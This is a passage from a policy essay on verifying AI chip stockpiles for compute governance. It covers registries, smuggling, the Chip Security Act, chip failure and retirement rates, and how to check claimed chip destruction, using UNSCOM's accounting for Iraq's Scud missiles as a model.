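Chips sold before the registry began would be harder to include. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* points out that developers are getting better at training models on mixed hardware in several places. An evader could combine registered chips with older unregistered ones and exceed a legal limit without the regulator noticing. But training in scattered locations is less efficient and needs more chips, which makes it harder to evade a registry that covers most chips. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*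 recommends a low threshold for registration, since listing a chip costs little and governments could decide later whether to watch it more closely.

### Resale and smuggling

The Soviet Union delivered the missiles to the Iraqi government, which kept nearly all of them until it used or destroyed them. AI chips often change hands, and the designer may lose track of them after the first sale.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a US Senate committee on 3 December 2026 that he believed computers containing Nvidia chips were being smuggled into China. *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) reports that he thought this happened after Nvidia had sold the chips to computer manufacturers. When a senator asked about the companies that eventually use the chips, Huang said it was hard to identify them because "they're not my customers". Nvidia may therefore have an excellent list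 of what it sold and to whom, but not know where many of the chips are.

*Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 study by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls the diversion of chips by smugglers indisputable but the exact volume unknown. In March 2026 US prosecutors charged three people with illegally transferring $2.5 billion worth of American servers and AI technology to China, according to Sputnik (2026), a Russian state news outlet. At the 2025 price of an H100, that sum would buy 80,000 chips. The number in this case was probably lower, because servers contain other expensive parts and newer chips cost more.

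C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, traced some of the routes through universities and through Southeast Asia. It also examined who owned a company that had imported $4.6 billion worth of chips. In late November 2026 the United States blacklisted the Singapore company Megaspeed over concerns that it helps smuggle Nvidia chips into China. The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang's Nvidia comeback tour takes him to a hostile Congress* (2026) adds that Blackwell chips were reportedly found in a Chinese data centre with ties to Megaspeed.

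Smuggling makes the list of current holders wrong but not the opening total, because a smuggled chip still came from a factory that could have registered it. Serial numbers would help correct the list, as they helped with the Scuds. If an inspector found a smuggled chip in China, investigators could use its number to identify the first buyer, then ask that buyer and each later one what they did with the chip. If inspectors did not find the chip, they would know only that it was not where it should be. It might be in China, or a legitimate new owner might have failed to report the purchase.

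Investigators can also follow a shipment without relying on records. *US Reportedly Hid Trackers in Shipments to Monitor AI Chips* (Crouse, 2025) summarises a Reuters report that US authorities hid tracking devices in the packaging of some AI server shipments, and sometimes inside the servers themselves. Like UNSCOM's aerial photographs, a tracker could help show that an account of where something had been was false. But trackers cover only the shipments that officials already thought worth watching.

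### Rented chips

Unlike a government using Scuds, an AI developer doesn't need to possess the chips it uses, because it can rent them in another country and use them over the internet. US lawmakers worry that Chinese companies get around the export rules this way.

A list of who holds each chip would not reveal this, because every chip would be where its owner said it was. Inspectors would also need the cloud company's customer records, but a customer might be a front for somebody else, like the companies that allegedly bought chips for Huawei. Whether this matters depends on what an agreement prohibits. Rented chips may be among the easier ones to count for a ban on secret stockpiles, since a cloud company needs its own inventory to run its business. But inspectors would need more than the list of holders to check compliance with a limit on what a particular country may train.

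### Chips made in the inspected country

A foreign supplier's list covers only what that supplier sold. China is promoting its own chip makers, which The Straits Times describes as still well behind Nvidia in capability. The more chips China makes for itself, the smaller the share of its chips that inspectors can check against Nvidia's records.

UNSCOM had the same difficulty with Iraqi-made warheads, for which it had to start from Iraq's own total. An agreement on AI chips could avoid this by putting inspectors in the factories before production begins.

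Baker describes several ways to do so. Inspectors could put instruments on the chip-making machines to measure output, track purchases of raw materials, and check everything that leaves through the factory gates. They could also compare the building with its declared plans to look for secret rooms. The number of factories is manageable, since *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* counts fewer than two dozen facilities in the world that could make advanced chips in 2023. But all these methods need the host country's consent, so they could support an agreement with China but not American export controls that China opposes.

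Without access to the factories, outsiders might be able to set an upper limit on the number of chips, as UNSCOM did for the warheads by counting imported rings. Most advanced AI chips need several stacks of a special fast memory, and most of that memory comes from a few companies in South Korea and the United States. Records of memory sales could show the maximum number of chips a country could have built from imports. The limit would be too low if the country made its own memory or had bought a large stock earlier.

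### American tracking rules in late 2026

In early December 2026, no US law required chip makers to track their exports, but Congress was considering one. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version in March 2026. That version, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), would give the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" on advanced chips that companies export or transfer abroad. The mechanism would have to make it possible to verify whether anyone had illegally diverted the chip.

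The bill doesn't specify how to do this. Companies might have to allow audits or inventories at the approved destination, vouch for the location themselves, or install a system that checks it over the internet. An inventory would be closest to UNSCOM's method. A company that had sold its chips could borrow others on the day of the audit, but the auditors would detect this if they read the serial numbers. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, objects that the bill calls for "periodic" audits instead of surprise visits, so owners could prepare for them. Iraq moved evidence even though UNSCOM had the right to arrive without notice.

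An internet check uses the speed of light to limit how far away a chip can be. A server at a known location sends a message to the chip and times the reply, which the chip signs with its secret key. No signal can travel more than about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the message and reply take 10 milliseconds there and back, the chip must be less than 1,500 kilometres away. A smuggler can delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away, but cannot make it seem closer than it is.

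CSET judges that such a system, backed by physical inspections when results look suspicious, would be the most robust and feasible option. It expects the system to produce leads and make smuggling more expensive, but warns that policymakers have paid too little attention to its shortcomings. It also recommends that a single body know where each chip is supposed to be, even after several resales, and that a certified outside party run the servers to avoid conflicts of interest. This arrangement would come close to the registry that the proposals for international agreements call for.

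The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026), Congressman Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says Nvidia representatives told him privately that the tracking was feasible. Nvidia had already announced Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers monitor their chips across several data centres, in December 2025. At the December hearing, Huang presented the tool as a way to detect smuggling but said some customers and countries might not accept it.

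By November, senators were trying to amend the annual defence bill to require mechanisms for verifying whether chips had gone to countries of concern, and to ban exports of certain very powerful chips to those countries (Mollenkamp, *Calls for Nvidia probes, new chip export limits intensify*, 2026). On 3 December Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, signalled his support for a group of chip bills that his committee's members wanted in the defence bill (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026).

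Even if Congress passes the committee's version of the Chip Security Act, the law would not produce a complete starting count. It would cover chips that companies export or transfer abroad, but not chips that American companies buy and use at home. China would be unlikely to accept a count that left those out.

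## Checking claims that AI chips have failed or been destroyed

Even a perfect starting list of AI chips would go out of date, because chips break and owners scrap them. If owners could remove a chip from the list just by reporting that it had failed or been destroyed, they could hide working chips the way Iraq could have hidden missiles by claiming to have launched them. Inspectors therefore need to know how many chips normally fail and what evidence a destroyed chip leaves.

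### How often chips fail

Some of the best public data on AI chip failures come from Delta, a supercomputer at the University of Illinois. It has 448 of Nvidia's A100 GPUs (graphics processors, the most common type of AI chip) and 608 of the newer H100s. *Story of Two GPUs* (Cui, Patke and colleagues, 2025) reports that the operators replaced four A100s in 895 days because they would not start, and two H100s in 146 days because of memory faults. *How Long Does a GPU Last?* (Zeoli, 2026) converts these figures into annual replacement rates of 0.36 per cent for the A100 and 0.82 per cent for the H100.

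These rates are rough. With only two replacements, the true H100 rate could be anywhere between about 0.1 and 3 per cent. The figures also leave out any chips that the operators replaced during initial testing, when errors were about ten times as frequent as in normal operation. Delta's chips were busy only about half the time, and a company training a large model would work its chips harder.

Other estimates of the failure rate are much higher. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, it had 419 unplanned interruptions in 54 days. Faulty GPUs caused 148 and faulty memory another 72. The journalist Anton Shilov extrapolated from these 220 to an annual failure rate of about 9 per cent, or 27 per cent over three years. Zeoli objects that Meta counted interruptions, not dead chips, and that most memory errors clear up after a restart. The Delta data support him, since Cui and colleagues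 logged 14,821 serious errors on the A100s but only four replacements.

Two other high figures are also poor guides to how many chips fail permanently. *ReviveMoE* (2026) reports that IBM had hardware failure rates of 2 to 5 per cent a month. Many of those failures needed repair by the vendor, but repaired hardware can go back into service. The website *GPU Useful Life* says the analyst Dylan Patel claimed that 15 per cent of Nvidia's Blackwell chips have to go back to the manufacturer. That figure is second-hand, and the site attributes the returns to early faults that testing can screen out.

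| Rate | What it measures | Chips affected out of 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.36% a year | A100s replaced on Delta | 3,600 a year |
| 0.82% a year | H100s replaced on Delta | 8,200 a year |
| 9% a year | Interruptions from chip and memory faults at Meta | Up to 90,000 a year, most of which probably kept working |
| 15% in total | Blackwell chips returned to the manufacturer | 150,000 |

Returned chips can make a registry inaccurate. The manufacturer might repair a returned chip and send it to another customer, while the first owner gets a replacement with a different serial number. If the first owner reports the original chip as failed, the registry will list it as failed even though another customer is using it.

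Genuine failures could leave a large gap in the count if owners kept poor records. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that there are 20.2 million frontier AI chips in the world. At the Delta rates, between 73,000 and 166,000 of them would fail each year. If owners threw away one in ten of the failed chips without reporting it, inspectors would be unable to account for 7,000 to 17,000 chips a year, even though nobody had hidden any.

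### When owners scrap working chips

More chips will probably leave the registry because their owners no longer want them than because they have failed. Google's cloud service shut down its last P100s, an older Nvidia chip, in September 2026, nine years after the chip's launch. Microsoft's cloud service retired the V100 after eight years. According to Zeoli, neither company retired the chips because they had stopped working. The head of Amazon's cloud business said in February 2026 that it had never retired an A100 server, according to the blogger Sean Goedecke. Goedecke also quotes an anonymous commenter who said their university cluster lost fewer than 20 per cent of its chips in six years. That could still be several times Delta's rate.

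Other writers expect much shorter lives. Fortune (2026) reports a calculation that AI hardware loses its value in about three years. In that calculation, an H100 earned a profit of $36,000 in its second year but lost more than $4,400 in its fourth. Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* (2025) reports that H100 rental prices had fallen from over $8 an hour to about $2.10. It argues that a data centre with limited power will eventually do better to replace old chips with more efficient ones.

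The disagreement is partly about which costs to count. The calculation in Fortune includes the purchase price, spread over the chip's life. An owner deciding whether to scrap a chip has already paid for it, so needs to cover only the running costs. Zeoli puts these at about $0.40 an hour for an A100, which still rents for at least $1.02. H100 rents also recovered in 2026. Tom's Hardware's *CoreWeave proves Nvidia's aging AI GPUs from 2020 can generate profit* reports that the cloud company CoreWeave has signed A100 contracts that run into 2029.

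How long chips stay in service matters more to inspectors than how often they fail. If owners of a million chips replace them evenly over three years, they dispose of about 333,000 a year. Over eight years, the figure is 125,000. In both cases, failed chips are only a small part of those disposed of.

Inspectors can also use these data to test a claim before they look at any scrap. If a state with a million H100s reported 100,000 failures in one year, it would be claiming a failure rate about 12 times Delta's. If it said it had scrapped 100,000 working chips, inspectors could ask why it had not sold them or rented them out. The state might have a good reason, such as needing the electricity for new chips, but it should then have records of those new chips.

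### What destruction does to a serial number

A working chip can report its serial number electronically, and newer chips can also prove their identity with a secret key. Once a chip stops working, it can do neither, and inspectors have to rely on whatever they can read or recognise in the remains.

Shredding might leave a label intact if the pieces are large, but the label is on the circuit board, so a legible number does not show what happened to the processor. Melting leaves nothing to read. UNSCOM tried to account for melted engine parts by weight, with little success. Weight would be even less useful for chips, because a worthless circuit board can weigh as much as a valuable one.

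Stripping a module for parts is harder to detect. A skilled workshop could move the processor and its memory to another board, then present the old board as the remains of a dead chip. The old board's serial number would be genuine and would match the manufacturer's list. Inspectors similarly worried that Iraq might have salvaged the turbopumps from Scud engines before blowing up the rest. It therefore makes sense to count the processor itself, even if it is in pieces and only the board has a number.

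It would be much easier to check a chip before it is destroyed. Inspectors could verify its identity electronically, then watch it being shredded. A chip that had already failed might not respond, so inspectors would have to compare its markings with the manufacturer's records and make sure the processor was still there.

### Proposals for witnessed destruction

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes a registry that would follow each chip from the factory to its destruction. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues has the most detailed rules for destruction. Broken, defective and surplus chips would still count as working chips until the coalition's technical body had arranged to certify their destruction. Nobody could destroy a chip without oversight and an approved method, which the draft leaves to an annex. The state would submit a certificate and could not salvage or resell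 any components without permission.

If inspectors count broken chips as working, owners have a reason to keep them, because a chip they throw away still counts as theirs. The extra work looks manageable. At Delta's H100 failure rate, a state with a million chips would have about 22 failures a day, and owners could store the dead chips until an inspector came to watch them destroy a batch. Scher and colleagues also suggest that governments buy broken chips at a reduced price, so that nobody repairs them for use at an unmonitored site.

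The draft also lets a state give up working chips by switching them off instead of destroying them, with inspectors continuously verifying that they stay off. The chips would remain available for counting, but the state could switch them on again if the agreement collapsed. The draft tries to deal with this by requiring a state that withdraws to send its larger groups of chips abroad or make them permanently unusable under supervision.

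A similar rule did not stop Iraq from blowing up 85 missiles in secret. A government that had left chips out of its first declaration might secretly destroy them for the same reason. That would clearly breach the treaty, but the coalition would still need to find out how many of the chips existed.

### An example with 100,000 chips

Suppose a state lists 1,000,000 chips, all as fast as an H100. Inspectors find 900,000. The state says that it destroyed the other 100,000 without witnesses, and it hands over the remains. If the inspectors can match these to the list at the rate that UNSCOM achieved for the missile engines, 83 in 85, the number left over is

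**100,000 × 2/85 ≈ 2,350 chips**

This rate is only an illustration, because nobody has tried to match the remains of 100,000 chips. UNSCOM was looking for large metal engines and had years to find them. Inspectors might do better if the owner had kept each chip in a labelled bag, or far worse with a heap of shredded circuit boards. UNSCOM's results for other items were much poorer. By early 1998 its team had found about 61 per cent of the special warheads it was looking for, and at that rate 39,000 of the 100,000 chips would be unaccounted for.

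The 2,350 chips are about 147 times the 16 H100s that Scher and colleagues would allow outside a monitored site. To reduce the 2,350 to 16, inspectors would have to match 99.984 per cent of the remains.

How much 2,350 chips matter depends on an agreement's limit on training. Koopmanschap and Barten compare the limits in four proposals. The draft by Scher and colleagues sets the limit at 10²⁴ operations, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* at 10²⁵, and both *A Narrow Path* and *Keep the Future Human* at 10²⁷.

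| Limit on one training run (operations) | Time for 2,350 H100s to reach it |
|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 5–12 days |
| 10²⁵ | 7 weeks to 4 months |
| 10²⁷ | 14–34 years |

The shorter times assume, as Scher and colleagues do, that each chip performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second by doing less precise arithmetic very efficiently. The longer times assume 4 × 10¹⁴. On either assumption, the missing chips would be a serious problem under the two lower limits but nearly useless for breaking the highest one. However, Koopmanschap and Barten expect better algorithms to reduce the computation needed for dangerous capabilities, so governments may have to lower their limits over time, and a hidden stock that was harmless at first could become a threat.

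Two missing Scuds were a much smaller danger than missing AI chips would be, because Iraq could have fired each missile only once. Chips can be used to train a model, which is a file the owner can copy and keep even after the chips have worn out or inspectors have found them.

But the 2,350 chips are dangerous only if somebody has a large number of them in working order. The subtraction would give the same answer if they were fragments in a hundred different scrapyards.

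### Checking a sample of the remains

UNSCOM could look for all 85 engines. Examining the remains of 100,000 chips would take far more work, so inspectors would probably check a random sample. Suppose that a share *p* of the listed remains is missing or false. The chance that one random check finds nothing wrong is 1 − *p*, and the chance that *n* checks all find nothing wrong is about (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance of finding at least one problem is therefore about

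**1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ**

If *p* is 1 per cent, for example, the chance that 300 checks find nothing is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent.

| Missing or false, out of 100,000 | Chance that 300 checks find at least one | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2,350 | 99.9% | About 130 |
| 1,000 | 95% | About 300 |
| 100 | 26% | About 3,000 |
| 17 | 5% | About 16,000 |

The last row is the smallest number of H100s that would break the rule on unmonitored groups. Inspectors can detect a large fraud by checking a small sample, but they would have to check many more chips to rule out a small one.

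The number of checks needed depends mainly on the share that is missing and hardly at all on the length of the list. Three hundred checks would work as well for 10 million chips as for 100,000, but a missing 1 per cent of 10 million is 100,000 chips. It is better to check every item on a short list. If UNSCOM had looked for only 30 of the 85 engines, chosen at random, it would have had a 42 per cent chance of overlooking both gaps.

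A sample can mislead if the state has time to prepare for it. If there were 2,350 false entries, a sample of 300 would include about seven of them. A state that learned which entries the inspectors had chosen could smash seven hidden chips overnight and present the pieces, and the inspectors would never suspect the other 2,343. The inspectors should therefore take custody of all the remains before they draw the sample.

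They should also check in both directions. Asking for the remains of chips on the list can reveal that some are missing, while looking up a piece of scrap on the list can reveal a chip that was never registered, or two sets of remains with the same number. Neither check is possible in the usual way if all the chips have gone through the same shredder and nobody can tell the pieces apart.

Even a well-run sample can't detect a chip that is on no list and has left no remains, or show what happened to each missing chip. If seven of the 300 checks failed, the best estimate would be that about 2,300 of the 100,000 sets of remains were missing or false, but the true number could easily be as low as 1,000 or as high as 4,700. The inspectors would know the serial numbers of only those seven, and would have to check the whole list to identify the others.

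### Looking for chips that still work

Inspectors of AI chips would have some advantages that UNSCOM lacked, because a chip is useful only while it is running, whereas a missile can lie in a pit for years without giving off any signal.

Chips need electricity and cooling to run. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that 10,000 H100s use about 10 megawatts, and consider sites of this size mostly detectable if nobody is trying to hide them. They cite a test in which software looked for data centres in satellite images. The software found every site above 10 megawatts in the sample and missed all four smaller ones, the largest of which used 3.2 megawatts.

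A satellite could well miss the 2,350 chips in the example. They would need only about 2.4 megawatts, and a data centre of that size can use the same kind of air-cooled equipment as a hospital or supermarket. Electricity records would not be enough to identify it, since between 1,300 and 30,000 data centres worldwide use more than a megawatt. The owner could also split the chips among 12-metre shipping containers, which can hold a hundred each, although training a model across many sites is less efficient.

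Power use is better at exposing a bigger lie. If the state had destroyed none of the 100,000 chips and was running them all in one place, they would draw about 100 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten think a site that large would be difficult to conceal, though not impossible. Matching the remains and watching for power use therefore complement each other, but neither would detect a few thousand hidden chips.

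Remote identity checks would help most with the 900,000 chips that the state says it still has. If those respond correctly, inspectors can concentrate on the rest. The checks cannot distinguish a hidden chip from a destroyed one, because neither will respond. An owner could hide a chip from the checks by keeping it off the internet, and could still use it to train a model. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* adds that current chips lack the mechanisms needed for remote location checks, and that owners cannot add them later unless the chip already has suitable firmware (built-in software).

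New chips could have a stronger safeguard. Scher and colleagues mention a licensing system in which chips would contain locks and need regular approval from several governments to keep working. If a state reported a chip as destroyed, the governments would stop approving it. A state that had hidden the chip would gain very little, because the chip would soon be useless unless someone broke the lock. But today's chips would not have such locks, and many may still be working in eight years.

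The chips' falling value only partly reduces the danger. A company has little reason to risk prosecution for chips it could rent cheaply, but a government with a secret project might not care whether the project made a profit. An old H100 does as many calculations a second as a new one. Hidden chips would become less dangerous mainly as newer chips outpaced them, and that might not happen under an agreement that froze AI development.

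A state that wanted a few thousand secret chips might not bother to fake their destruction. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers had already brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China by late 2025. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* says a census could reduce the unaccounted-for computing power to a level comparable with other minor sources, such as consumer chips. Until a census did that, 2,350 unmatched chips would be one of the smaller gaps in the account.
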